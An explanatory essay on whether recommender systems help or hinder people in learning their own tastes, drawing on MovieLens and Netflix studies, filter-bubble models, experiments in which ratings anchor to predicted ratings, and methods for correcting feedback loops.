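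For each user, the researchers set aside 20 of the films she had rated. After each remaining film in her history, the recommender picked one of these 20 for her. Because she had already rated all 20, the researchers never had to guess her rating of the chosen film. If her highest rating among the 20 was a 5 and she had given the chosen film a 3, the regret was 2. The recommender used a standard low-rank method, trained on the ratings of 5,040 other people and on the user's own ratings so far.

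In the first exercise, Rafieian and Zuo kept the films in the order each user had rated them. They compared the recommender with three other ways of choosing among the 20 films. One picked the film with the highest average rating. Another simulated a viewer who gradually learned her weights for the 51 features. The last simulated a viewer who knew her weights from the start. The researchers estimated these weights from all her ratings.

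The recommender had the lowest regret over 400 films, and it soon did better than even the viewer who knew her tastes. The result was similar when Rafieian and Zuo replaced the tags with 20 summary features that captured 80% of the variation in all the tags. The recommender also did better at ranking the 20 films and at finding the user's top ten. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), earlier studies show that personalised recommendations increase how much people consume. Rafieian and Zuo's results suggest that they can also help people choose films they enjoy more.

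But the gap between the recommender and the viewer with known tastes is an imperfect measure of g. A real person can also consider the cast, the trailer or a friend's advice, and none of the 100 most common tags names an actor or director. On the other hand, tags such as "great ending" and "predictable" give the simulated viewer other people's opinions of the film before she watches it. Rafieian and Zuo count these tags as search features because the film's web page displays them.

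The benefit also varied with how unusual a user's tastes were. Rafieian and Zuo divided users into five groups by how closely their ratings followed the average ratings. The recommender's advantage over the viewer who was still learning was largest for the middle groups. Users with mainstream tastes gained less because the average rating already predicted what they would like. Users with the most unusual tastes also gained less, because other people's ratings were poor predictors of theirs. The simulated viewers in that group struggled to learn their tastes too, so the result doesn't mean that people with unusual tastes would do better alone.

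### What the follower doesn't learn

In the second exercise, Rafieian and Zuo let the simulated viewers choose from the films the real user had rated, apart from the 20. One chose by Thompson sampling and the other followed the recommender. Both started by expecting to enjoy each film as much as its average rating suggested, and were equally unsure about every weight.

The self-chooser's beliefs moved away from this starting point faster than those of the viewer who always followed the recommender. This was true of both the average change in estimates and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It was also true when both viewers began with the knowledge a self-chooser would have after 40, 80 or 120 films.

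The divergence measures how far a viewer's beliefs move from where they started, not how accurate they become. A viewer with average tastes should hardly change her estimates at all, while another could change hers a lot in the wrong direction. The divergence also rises when a viewer only becomes more confident. If her estimate for one feature stays the same and its variance falls from 1 to 0.1, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.70. Zero-surprise playlists can have the same effect. Rafieian and Zuo could instead have measured the distance to each user's weights, which they had already estimated from her full set of ratings.

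Their other measure, counterfactual regret, is more informative. It is the regret a user would have if the recommender were switched off and she chose for herself. Suppose a viewer's true enjoyment is 8 points for thrillers, 7 for comedies and 3 for documentaries. She expects 4 from comedies and 6 from documentaries, but her recommender shows her only thrillers, so her regret is zero and she never discovers either mistake. One evening the recommender is off and no thrillers are available. She picks a documentary and gets 3 points instead of the 7 she would have got from a comedy, so her counterfactual regret is 4.

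The table shows how the simulated viewers compared on the 20 films.

| Viewer | Who chose her earlier films | Who chooses from the 20 films | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Recommender | Recommender | Lowest |
| Self-chooser | Viewer | Viewer | Middle |
| Follower with the recommender off | Recommender | Viewer | Highest |

Comparing the last two rows separates the effect on learning from the effect of the system's knowledge of the films. Both viewers choose alone and began with the same beliefs, so they differ only in what they have watched. The follower's counterfactual regret was consistently higher than the self-chooser's regret, which suggests that she had learned less from her earlier films.

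Some of that difference may come from how she chooses. If she uses Thompson sampling on the 20 films, as the definition of counterfactual regret implies, she experiments more when she is less certain. Two viewers with the same best guesses could therefore have different counterfactual regret.

Unlike a real catalogue, the simulation's supply of films can run out, which also affects the result. If a simulated viewer can't watch the same film twice, a user with 430 ratings has 410 films to watch after Rafieian and Zuo set 20 aside. After all 410, the follower and the self-chooser would have the same beliefs, because they would have seen the same films and the order doesn't affect the result of the updating rule. So for such a user, the exercise can show that following the recommender delays learning, but not that it preserves a mistake forever.

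The data also leave out the films most likely to correct a viewer's mistaken beliefs about her tastes. Someone who wrongly thinks she dislikes documentaries may never have watched or rated one, so neither of her simulated versions can discover that she likes them. The 400 users had also rated unusually many films, and people who have rated fewer may have more to learn about their tastes.

All the learning was simulated, and no real users reported what they believed about their tastes. The simulated follower learns only by watching films, not from the recommendations themselves. In the field experiment in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, however, recommendations changed what people believed about films, so a real follower might learn more than the simulated one. Rafieian and Zuo suggest a long randomised experiment to check their findings.

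### When following need not slow learning

Rafieian and Zuo don't expect following the recommender to harm a viewer's learning if the recommendations vary enough for her to work out her preferences. Della Lena and colleagues derive the same condition using the smallest eigenvalue of the co-occurrence matrix. Whether a recommender meets this condition depends partly on the viewer. Even a system that only tries to please her will recommend a varied selection if she loves a few films in each of many genres, but it may recommend little outside her favourite genre if she has one clear favourite.

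Rafieian and Zuo think the system is likely to narrow its selection too early because it learns so quickly. They compare the upper bounds for the two viewers and conclude that, if both start equally uncertain, the system's losses while learning are smaller by a ratio of about √(r/s), where r is the number of factors and s the number of features. With 5 factors and 50 features, the ratio is 0.32. With the 40 factors from their illustration and the 51 features in the film data, it is 0.89, so the system would have little advantage. Its speed on MovieLens therefore suggests either that far fewer factors mattered there or that other people's ratings gave it a good start.

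### Switching the recommender off at random

Rafieian and Zuo propose making the recommender unavailable at random, with a fixed probability p for each film. The viewer follows the recommender when it is available and otherwise chooses by Thompson sampling. At p = 0 she always follows the recommender, and at p = 1 she always chooses for herself.

With p = 0.3, her counterfactual regret was comparable to the self-chooser's, while her actual regret stayed close to the follower's. For some values of p, both kinds of regret were lower than the self-chooser's. Rafieian and Zuo argue that making the recommender occasionally unavailable could therefore be better than privacy rules that ban personalised recommendations.

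The paper defines p inconsistently. In the appendix's pseudocode, p is the probability that the recommender is available, so 0.3 would mean that it is off 70% of the time. But the main text defines p as the probability that it is off, and the introduction credits the result to "a small amount of randomization", which fits 30% better than 70%.

Even at 30%, the remedy can increase a viewer's average regret. Suppose regret is 0.6 points per film for the follower and 1.0 for the self-chooser. A viewer who does as well as the self-chooser on the evenings when she picks the film will average 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72. She loses 30% of the recommender's benefit, unless her own choices also help the system improve its recommendations. That loss may be worth accepting if she will often have to choose without the system, but not if she never will.

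The remedy also depends on what she does when the recommender is off. In the simulation, she explores because Thompson sampling leads her to try films she is unsure about. Real people do this only some of the time. In the experiment in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people generally chose to learn about the options they were less sure of. But when their overall uncertainty was especially high, they avoided those options, and they also tended to repeat earlier choices. Someone who has followed a recommender for years may be unsure about most other kinds of film, so on her evenings off she might pick more of what it usually shows her.

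She may not notice how little she knows about her own tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied people who learned about artificial categories from a selection that an algorithm had personalised. According to PsyPost's *personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence study finds*, participants felt sure of their answers even about items from categories they had never seen. The task didn't involve tastes, but a viewer with the same misplaced confidence would see little reason to explore other films.

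## What MovieLens users believed about films they had not seen

A recommender could change the mind of a viewer who avoids documentaries by telling her she would like a particular one, and she may then try a film she would otherwise have skipped. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, her beliefs change only after she watches a film and is surprised by it.

### How a viewer can confine herself

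*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models a viewer who judges unseen films by their similarity to films she has seen. A "filter bubble" is a narrowing of what someone watches or reads, which people usually blame on personalisation. The model could explain why, in an earlier study, MovieLens users watched increasingly similar films even when they weren't following recommendations.

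The viewer learns exactly how much she enjoys a film by watching it once, and she never watches it again. She always picks the film that currently looks best, so she doesn't explore on purpose. The films form a ring, and the closer two films are, the better her enjoyment of one predicts her enjoyment of the other.

Suppose a user has watched film 0 out of four films, numbered 0 to 3. Films 1 and 3 are next to it, and film 2 is two steps away. Before watching it, she expected 0 points from every film, with a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between films two steps apart. If film 0 gave her 0.5 points, she now expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from each of its neighbours and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from film 2. Her variance falls to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for the neighbours and 1 − 0.25² = 0.94 for film 2. She expects more from the neighbours than from film 2 and is less uncertain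 about them, so she watches one of them.

If film 0 gave her −0.5 points instead, the variances are the same but the expectations turn negative. Film 2 now has the highest expected enjoyment, but it is also the film she is least sure about. The model assumes that she subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

value = expected enjoyment − (γ/2) × variance

Here γ measures how much she dislikes risk.

| After a disappointing film 0 | Film 1 or 3 | Film 2 |
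|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Value if γ = 0 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Value if γ = 1 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| Value if γ = 2 | −1.00 | −1.06 |

If γ is above 4/3, she picks a film similar to the one she disliked because she knows roughly what to expect, even though no algorithm has restricted her choice. If γ is lower, she moves on to film 2 and may never find out that she would have loved film 1.

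A recommender can change her choice without raising her expectations of any film. Suppose half the variance comes from qualities that all viewers value equally, and the recommender tells her that all four films are average in that respect. This leaves her expectations the same but halves her variances. With γ at 2, the neighbours are now worth −0.63 and film 2 is worth −0.59, so she tries film 2.

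Aridor and colleagues simulated viewers who each chose 20 films out of 200. Without recommendations, viewers tended to choose films increasingly similar to their previous choice, especially if they disliked risk or if similar films gave similar enjoyment. Some viewers got recommendations based on the part of each film's value that everyone shares, but not the part specific to each person. They chose more varied films and enjoyed them more. When enjoyment of one film didn't help predict enjoyment of similar films, recommendations made no difference to variety.

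Among viewers who didn't mind risk and had no recommender, those who watched the most varied films enjoyed them less on average. This was because viewers who found a film they liked went on to watch similar ones, while those who were disappointed kept trying different kinds.

The recommender also made viewers' choices more alike. The researchers measured this by taking all the films that either of two viewers had watched and calculating the share that both had watched. The share was highest with the recommender, lowest without it, and in between for viewers who knew exactly how much they would enjoy every film. So the recommender made viewers' choices overlap more than their tastes justified, because it gave everyone the same information about what people in general like.

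*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which average ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, average ratings left mean earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. Algorithmic recommendations and ratings from consumers of the same type both did better.

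The model also implies that an accurate recommendation can be useless. Someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick* already expects to enjoy its sequel, so recommending the sequel tells her little. Identifying useful recommendations requires data on what she expects from films she hasn't seen, which few platforms ask for.

### Asking users what they expected

Aridor and Gonçalves, with three other researchers, later asked MovieLens users what they believed about films they had not seen, in a preregistered field experiment. MovieLens is a free, non-commercial site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. Users rate films they have watched elsewhere, and the site predicts how they would rate others. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the experiment. The researchers later revised the paper as *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, but the numbers here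 come from the 2022 version.

Between late March and the end of October 2021, the researchers approached 4,572 active users who had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films. Of these, 1,452 enrolled. The main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They split this list into groups of three films with neighbouring ranks, then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets:

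- Control films didn't appear in the surveys or among the site's "top picks".
- Survey-only films could appear in the surveys but not among the top picks.
- Recommended films could appear in both.

The study compares sets of films rather than groups of users. Every user had films in all three sets, and the sets had almost identical predicted ratings, so a difference in viewing between the sets shows the effect of the surveys or the recommendations.

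When users visited MovieLens, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, they gave the rating they expected, from half a star to five stars, and said how sure they were on a five-point scale. The survey didn't show the site's predicted ratings, and users couldn't click through for details. They then reached the home page, where the top row showed eight recommended films with their predicted ratings. The next survey asked again about some of the same films, including ones the site had just recommended and similar ones it hadn't.

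### Being shown a film and being recommended it

MovieLens can't track whether users watch a film, so the researchers inferred it in two ways. The first measure counted a film as watched if the user rated it during the experiment. The stricter measure also required the user to have earlier marked the film as unseen, or to have given a viewing date within the experiment. The table shows the percentage of films that users watched according to each measure.

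| Films included | Measure | Control | Survey only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 per user | Any rating | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| All 750 per user | Stricter | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Groups with a film that users were shown | Any rating | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Groups with a film that users were shown | Stricter | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

By the stricter measure, seeing a film's title and poster in a survey raised viewing by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. The survey's effect looks larger when any rating counts as a viewing, probably because some users saw a title, remembered watching the film years ago, and rated it.

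The 1.8 points cannot be attributed to the predicted rating alone, because a recommendation also put the film in the most prominent row of the home page, labelled it a top pick and linked to more details. The user also saw the film at least once more than if it had only been in a survey. To isolate the effect of the rating, the researchers would have had to place films in the same row with and without the number.

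Recommendations did lead users to look for more information. Users opened the details page, which has a trailer, synopsis and cast list, for 1.2% of the survey-only films that the researchers tracked and 5.7% of the comparable recommended films. Asking users about a film without recommending it had no such effect.

### Small changes in belief

On average, recommendations had no clear effect on what users expected from a film or how sure they were. They had an effect only on users who were initially unsure. For users who had chosen the least certain answer, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved their expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction. It also reduced their uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where adjacent answers are 0.25 apart. For users near the middle of the certainty scale, the estimated effects are close to zero.

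Users who opened a film's details page moved their expectations about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction than users who didn't. But users chose which pages to open, so the page may not have caused all of that difference.

The researchers conclude that recommendations influence viewing largely by giving people information. But the recorded changes in belief seem too small to explain most of the extra viewing. Users were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to watch a film for each additional star they expected, and about 3 points less likely if they were completely unsure than if they were completely sure. If those relationships are causal, the changes in belief among the least certain users would raise viewing by only about 0.1 points. The true contribution could be larger, because users who watched a film straight after the recommendation never reported a second expectation. Some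 of the remaining effect may come from users seeing a good film when they are choosing what to watch.

Users who were unsure about a film changed their beliefs the most, but recommendations raised their viewing of it the least. The effect on viewing was about 2.5 points smaller for the films users were least sure about than for those they were surest about. A person usually learns more from watching a film she is unsure about, but in this experiment recommendations mostly got people to watch films they already felt they understood.

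These users were very experienced with films and with the site. According to the 2026 abstract of *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, recommendations shape beliefs and consumption particularly among less experienced consumers. People who are still learning their tastes may therefore respond more to recommendations than the 2022 averages suggest.

### Whether the site knew better

Moving toward the site's prediction corrects a mistake only if the prediction is more accurate than the user's guess. MovieLens later put a similar question on its home page for a much larger group of users, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) released the answers to other researchers. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used them to compare users' guesses with the site's predictions.

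Users ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts but gave expected ratings for about 26,000 combinations of user and film. In 551 of these, the user rated the film at least a day later. The table compares the expected ratings with three other forecasts of the same ratings. The combined model uses predictions from several recommenders the researchers trained, along with facts about the film and the user. The last column shows how often each forecast correctly predicted which of two films a user would rate higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

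| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

On average, MovieLens overestimated the later ratings by half a star, while users' guesses were almost exactly right. So the users in the field experiment who moved toward the site's prediction may not have become more accurate, and some may have become too optimistic. Most of the 551 films came from the hundred that the site ranked highest for each user. The site's predictions for such films are similar, which makes the films hard to rank. In a broader sample of 60 films, the correlation with later ratings was 0.54 for the site's predictions and 0.84 for the users' guesses.

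A better recommender could still help. Chen and colleagues predicted ratings by combining a user's guess with the forecast of a recommender they had trained. The two contributed about equally, so each contained information the other lacked. The trained recommenders also ranked a single user's films about as well as the user did, as far as the small sample could show.

Some people might have remembered their guess and rated the film to match it. The researchers checked this with 238 films that users had rated at least a month before the prompt but then said they hadn't seen. The guesses couldn't have influenced those ratings, and the correlation was still 0.67. But users may have half remembered the films, and the trained recommenders did at least as well on them.

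The comparison includes only films that people went on to watch and rate, so it leaves out any they avoided by mistake, which is where the hot stove effect would do the most harm. The few low guesses that users did test were fairly accurate, since films they expected to rate half a star received 0.7 stars on average. But people may have unusual reasons for watching a film they expect to hate, and their guesses about the films they never watch could be less accurate.

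### How much Netflix's recommendations change viewing

The MovieLens experiment covered about a thousand film enthusiasts, while *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* examines about 2 million American Netflix users choosing among roughly 7,000 titles over five weeks in early 2025. The researchers, most of whom worked at Netflix, built a model that separates a user's existing interest in a title from the extra appeal it gains by appearing on her home page. They then simulated what would happen if Netflix chose its recommendations differently.

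| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| An older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The random version also fills the home page with recommendations, so the 16% is only the gain from choosing them well instead of at random. Concentration is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing. A 42.5% increase in concentration is like going from 100 equally popular titles to about 70.

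The researchers tested the model by changing how often Netflix showed certain kinds of titles to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This supports its predictions for modest changes to the home page. Replacing the whole system would be a much larger change, and users might stop trusting the recommendations, which would increase the losses.

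Someone who is recommended a title on Netflix is more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. In the study, about 51% of this difference exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 7% is the effect that displaying the title would have on an average user. The remaining 42% arises because the people Netflix selects respond more strongly than average.

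The 42% figure shows that Netflix puts titles in front of the right people, but not that it corrects their beliefs about those titles. In the model, a recommendation adds the same appeal to a title for every user. Suppose this triples everyone's chance of watching it. An average user goes from 0.1% to 0.3%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points, while a user who already liked the look of the title goes from 1% to 3%, a gain of 2 points. The larger gain counts as a stronger response, although both users may have learned the same thing from the recommendation.

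The popularity-based replacement would have a similar effect to the recommender in the filter-bubble model, which made viewers more alike by giving them all the same information. But the concentration figure covers all users together, so it doesn't show whether any one person's viewing would become narrower. The researchers also decline to estimate how much users benefit, because people might watch more for reasons that affect their welfare differently.

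### From single films to whole genres

A viewer who raises her expectations for one documentary may still believe that she dislikes documentaries. In the field experiment, the researchers used descriptive tags to measure how similar films were, and found that users expected to give similar films similar ratings, as the filter-bubble model assumes. Users were also more certain about unseen films that resembled ones they had watched, but not noticeably more certain about films that resembled ones the site had recommended. This suggests that people learn about a type of film mainly by watching examples of it. However, the researchers didn't control what users watched, and users who were more certain weren't necessarily more accurate.

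None of these studies shows whether people's beliefs about genres or features became more accurate over months. The MovieLens experiment compared users' expectations for the same film from one survey to the next, but every participant received recommendations throughout, so there was no comparison group without them. Chen and colleagues compared guesses with later ratings but didn't test whether users' guesses improved as they watched more. The Netflix data contain no expectations, and Rafieian and Zuo tracked the learning of simulated MovieLens viewers, not real ones.

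To measure long-term learning, researchers would have to assign people, rather than films, to different recommenders. They could ask each person how much she expected to like unseen films in many genres, then have her watch and rate a random few, including some she expected to dislike. They would do this at the start and again several months later. If a recommender helps people learn their tastes, the gap between expectations and ratings should shrink faster for its users than for the other participants, even in genres it seldom recommends.

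## When a user's mistakes enter the recommender's data

An experiment like that would rely on ratings to measure how much people enjoyed each film. But MovieLens shows users its predicted ratings, and seeing a prediction can move a user's own rating closer to it. The service then trains on ratings that its predictions have influenced.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes three laboratory experiments on whether a recommender's predicted rating changes the rating a user gives. In the first, 206 people in seven groups watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Six of the groups also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had made up these ratings, showing 1.5 stars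 to three groups and 4.5 to the other three.

Some groups saw the predicted rating before the episode, and others saw it only afterwards. The researchers also varied how much reason people had to trust it. Most groups read only that the recommender predicted they would give the show that rating, but two groups read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted each person's rating of a television show, and the researchers raised or lowered the prediction before showing it. The third experiment used jokes, and each participant saw predictions altered by different amounts.

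People's own ratings moved toward the predicted rating they saw. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the journal version of the work, reports that the effect was proportional to how much the prediction had been altered and depended on how reliable the system seemed. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a later review by the same researchers, puts the average shift at about 0.35 stars for every star added to or taken from the prediction. They found the effect with films, television shows, songs and jokes. Average ratings from other users have about as much influence as personalised predictions, and displaying both has no more effect than displaying one.

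Predicted ratings also affected how much people would pay, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the laboratory ratings, where participants had no money at stake. The review describes experiments in which people named their own price for digital songs, up to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised the price they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

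### Whether the enjoyment moves or only the rating

What the user learns depends on which of the two the prediction changes. The listener gets 5 points from a jazz track and 7 from a folk track but expects only 4 from folk. Suppose the recommender makes the same mistake and shows her a prediction of 4 for folk. If her enjoyment itself moves 35% of the way towards the prediction, a folk track gives her 7 − 0.35 × 3 = 5.95 points. Her estimate settles there while the prediction stays at 4. She still discovers that she prefers folk, but only because its advantage is large. If folk were really worth 5.5 points to her, she would experience about 4.98 and keep choosing jazz.

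If the prediction changes only what she reports, she learns that folk is worth 7, but the recommender records 5.95. The prediction could also change her memory. She might enjoy the track fully but remember it as closer to the prediction, and a belief she later forms from that memory would be wrong too.

A prediction can change people's reports or memories of an experience without changing the experience itself. In an earlier study by Cosley and others, which Adomavicius and colleagues built on, people re-rated films they had already seen and rated. Their ratings were consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw one that was a point above or below their original rating, their new ratings shifted in the same direction, although the prediction couldn't have changed how much they had enjoyed the film at the time. Likewise, the groups who saw a prediction only after the sitcom ended had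 already watched the episode, but they had had no time to forget it. Comparing them with the groups who saw the prediction beforehand tests whether it changes the experience as it happens. Adomavicius and colleagues still list that possibility in their review, alongside uncertain memory and trust in the system.

Trust would explain why a tentative prediction had a different effect from a confident one. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four may reasonably treat a good system's prediction as evidence. But it isn't new evidence for the system, which calculated the prediction itself. If the system counts her rating as a new observation, it counts the same information twice.

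The song prices don't show whether the predictions changed how much people enjoyed the songs. Someone might pay more because she trusts the system's prediction that she will like the song in future, even if she enjoyed the sample no more. A better test would be to wait a month, hide the predictions, and see whether people still chose the songs with inflated ratings more often. According to the review, researchers have done little work on whether the effect lasts even a day. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that predictions distort the recommender's data, but much weaker evidence that they distort what users learn about themselves.

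### Attempts to remove the effect

In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether seven display designs, all related to ones in commercial use, would reduce the influence of predicted ratings on users' own ratings. People's ratings shifted less when they saw the prediction as a graphic rather than a number, but no design removed the effect. Part of the problem was that the prediction and the user's rating often used the same scale, which made it easy for users to carry the predicted value over to their own rating.

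Leaving out the predicted rating worked better. The review reports that lists of recommended items without predicted ratings caused no detectable shift in later ratings. A service could therefore keep recommending a film and still collect a rating less influenced by its prediction, though the user would no longer see how strongly the system favours the film.

Other researchers have tried to correct ratings after collecting them. The review describes a method that assumes people conform to earlier ratings when these are close to an item's real quality but react against them when they are far off. The method improved predictions somewhat. In the laboratory experiments, however, the displayed number steadily pulled ratings towards it across the range tested, and the review says the assumed reaction against distant ratings still needs an experimental test.

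### How biased ratings build up

Suppose a user would give a film four stars, but the service predicts two. If she shifts her rating 35% of the way towards the prediction, she reports 3.3. The service's error now looks like 1.3 stars instead of 2, so the service appears more accurate than it is.

Suppose she keeps rating similar films, and the service moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each new rating. After ten films, its error would shrink from 2 stars to 0.21 if her ratings were unbiased, but only to 0.50 if they were anchored. Anchoring slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, as long as she keeps rating these films. But a service that predicts she will give them two stars has little reason to recommend ten of them.

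Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, simulated what happens when a system repeatedly trains on such ratings. The system's predictions became less accurate over time, and the items that users consumed became less relevant to them and less varied. Large biases did disproportionate harm. The simple calculation gives a similar pattern. Without anchoring, the service needs about three ratings to halve its error, but it needs five if users move 35% of the way towards the prediction and eleven if they move 70%.

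The damage was greatest for items that were less popular or had less distinctive content. An unpopular item has few ratings, so each biased rating probably has more influence. The 2022 version also tested deliberate tampering and found that briefly altering the predictions for a few items had long-lasting effects on what users consumed.

Zhou and colleagues found that past ratings alone were unlikely to be enough to remove the bias. A rating of 3.3 could come from a user who thought the film was worth four stars and saw a prediction of two, or from one who thought it was worth 3.3 and saw no prediction. If the service has logged the prediction and knows that this user shifts her ratings 35% of the way toward it, it can recover her real opinion as (3.3 − 0.35 × 2) / 0.65 = 4. In practice, it would know only the average shift, which presumably varies from person to person.

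### An early simulation of the loop

Many services learn mostly from users' choices. But people tend to choose from the top of a list, so a choice reflects where the system put an item as well as how much the person wanted it.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* was an influential early attempt to simulate the consequences. It divides a user's enjoyment of an item, V, into a part P that she can foresee and a part Q that she can't:

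V = P + Q

In every round, each of 100 users picks the item with the highest value of P × n^(−0.8), where P is how much she expects to enjoy the item and n is its position in her list of recommendations. The factor n^(−0.8) is 1 for the first item and 0.16 for the tenth, so she picks the tenth item over the first only if she expects to enjoy it more than six times as much.

These users hardly misjudge their own tastes. P makes up 98% of V on average, and the simulation's settings keep this share almost the same for every item, so ranking the items by P gives nearly the same order as ranking by V. Their tastes are fixed and they never learn. The main reason they miss items they would enjoy more is that they favour the top of the list.

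The researchers tested four recommenders, based on popularity, item content, friends' choices and the standard low-rank method. They compared each with an ideal recommender that was given V. To see how alike users became, they paired each user with the user the system scored as most similar and measured the overlap between the pair's choices, as Aridor and colleagues did for film viewers.

When a system trained only once, this overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When it retrained after every round, the overlap rose further above the ideal, without a matching gain in users' enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal recommender generally overlapped most with their neighbours, probably because the system described people with unusual tastes poorly and so treated them like someone else.

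As in the filter-bubble model, recommendations in this simulation made people's choices more alike than their tastes, even though these users knew their tastes almost perfectly. Because they knew them so well, the simulation can't show whether a recommender slows learning.

### Whether the loop narrows what one person consumes

People can become more alike while each consumes a wider range of things, which researchers call the "diversity paradox". Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested this by simulating two years of purchases and music listening, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They tried eight recommenders, retraining them every month.

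For each purchase or play, a simulated user either picked from the recommender's top 20 or chose alone. The researchers varied how often users picked from the top 20, from never to always. They measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes each of her items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her consumption goes to one of them.

| Comparison | Amazon | Last.fm |
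|---|---|---|
| One person's consumption after two years, if users follow the recommender more | Slightly more even with some recommenders, little change with others | Much more even |
| One person's consumption over the two years, at a fixed rate of following | Less even | Less even |
| Everyone's consumption together, if users follow the recommender more | Generally more concentrated on popular items | Little change |
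| Overlap between users, if they follow the recommender more | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the increase in individual diversity is illusory, because each person's consumption becomes steadily more concentrated once the loop starts. They also cite earlier studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the diversity of people's listening.

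But their simulation doesn't show that the recommender causes the narrowing, because consumption narrowed at a similar pace however often users followed the recommendations, even when they never did. Users who chose alone drew 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from the items most popular with everyone, so their consumption would probably have narrowed without any recommender.

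The measure may also exaggerate the decline. From its definition, the coefficient seems to cover a user's whole history, in which case it can rise even if her habits stay the same. Suppose a listener plays her favourite artist once and one new artist once each day. Her coefficient is 0.17 after two days, 0.41 after ten and 0.49 after a hundred.

A lower coefficient doesn't always mean people have explored more, either. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that one recommender spread Last.fm users' plays more evenly across artists they already listened to, without leading them to new ones. A listener who undervalues folk would learn nothing about it from that kind of diversity.

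How much a recommender concentrates viewing on popular items may depend on how good the recommender is. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved viewing from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The researchers attribute this shift to the system extracting more precise information about each user from limited data, so that it relies less on overall popularity. Like the earlier Netflix figures, these results are for all users combined.

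### Correcting for what the system chose to show

A recommender's data are biased partly because it shows people what it already expects them to like. Suppose a listener would give five stars to ten of a service's folk tracks and one star to the other ten, an average of three. The service can partly predict which ones she will like, so each five-star track has an 80% chance of being played to her and each one-star track has a 20% chance. She will typically hear and rate eight five-star tracks and two one-star tracks, so her recorded ratings will average 4.2.

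The service can correct this by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that it would play the track. Each good track then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each bad one 1/0.2 = 5 times. Each kind has a total weight of 10, so the weighted average is 3.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adapts this idea to systems that retrain repeatedly. In its example, one user likes drama and horror films and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system by chance recommends dramas to both at first, both rate them highly, and it may keep recommending dramas and treat the two users as having the same tastes. Recommending a science-fiction film would reveal the difference. The weights can be calculated from how likely the system was to recommend each film given its estimates at the time, so they require no other information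 about the users.

The basic method requires that the system could recommend any film at any time. Most services don't meet this requirement, if only because they avoid recommending the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore use a user's earlier rating in place of the later ones she couldn't give. This works if every film had some chance of being recommended to her at some point and her reaction to it would stay the same over time.

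They tested the method on a version of the early simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The correction lowered the mean squared error of the system's predictions from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier method lowered it to 1.90. The correction also improved accuracy in two other simulations, although a system trained on randomly chosen items usually did better.

The correction made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on MovieLens data, but more alike in one modelled on the early simulation. Training on random items also made them more alike in the second case. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback loops don't always cause homogenisation and can sometimes reduce it. The amount of data and the method used to fit it may matter more.

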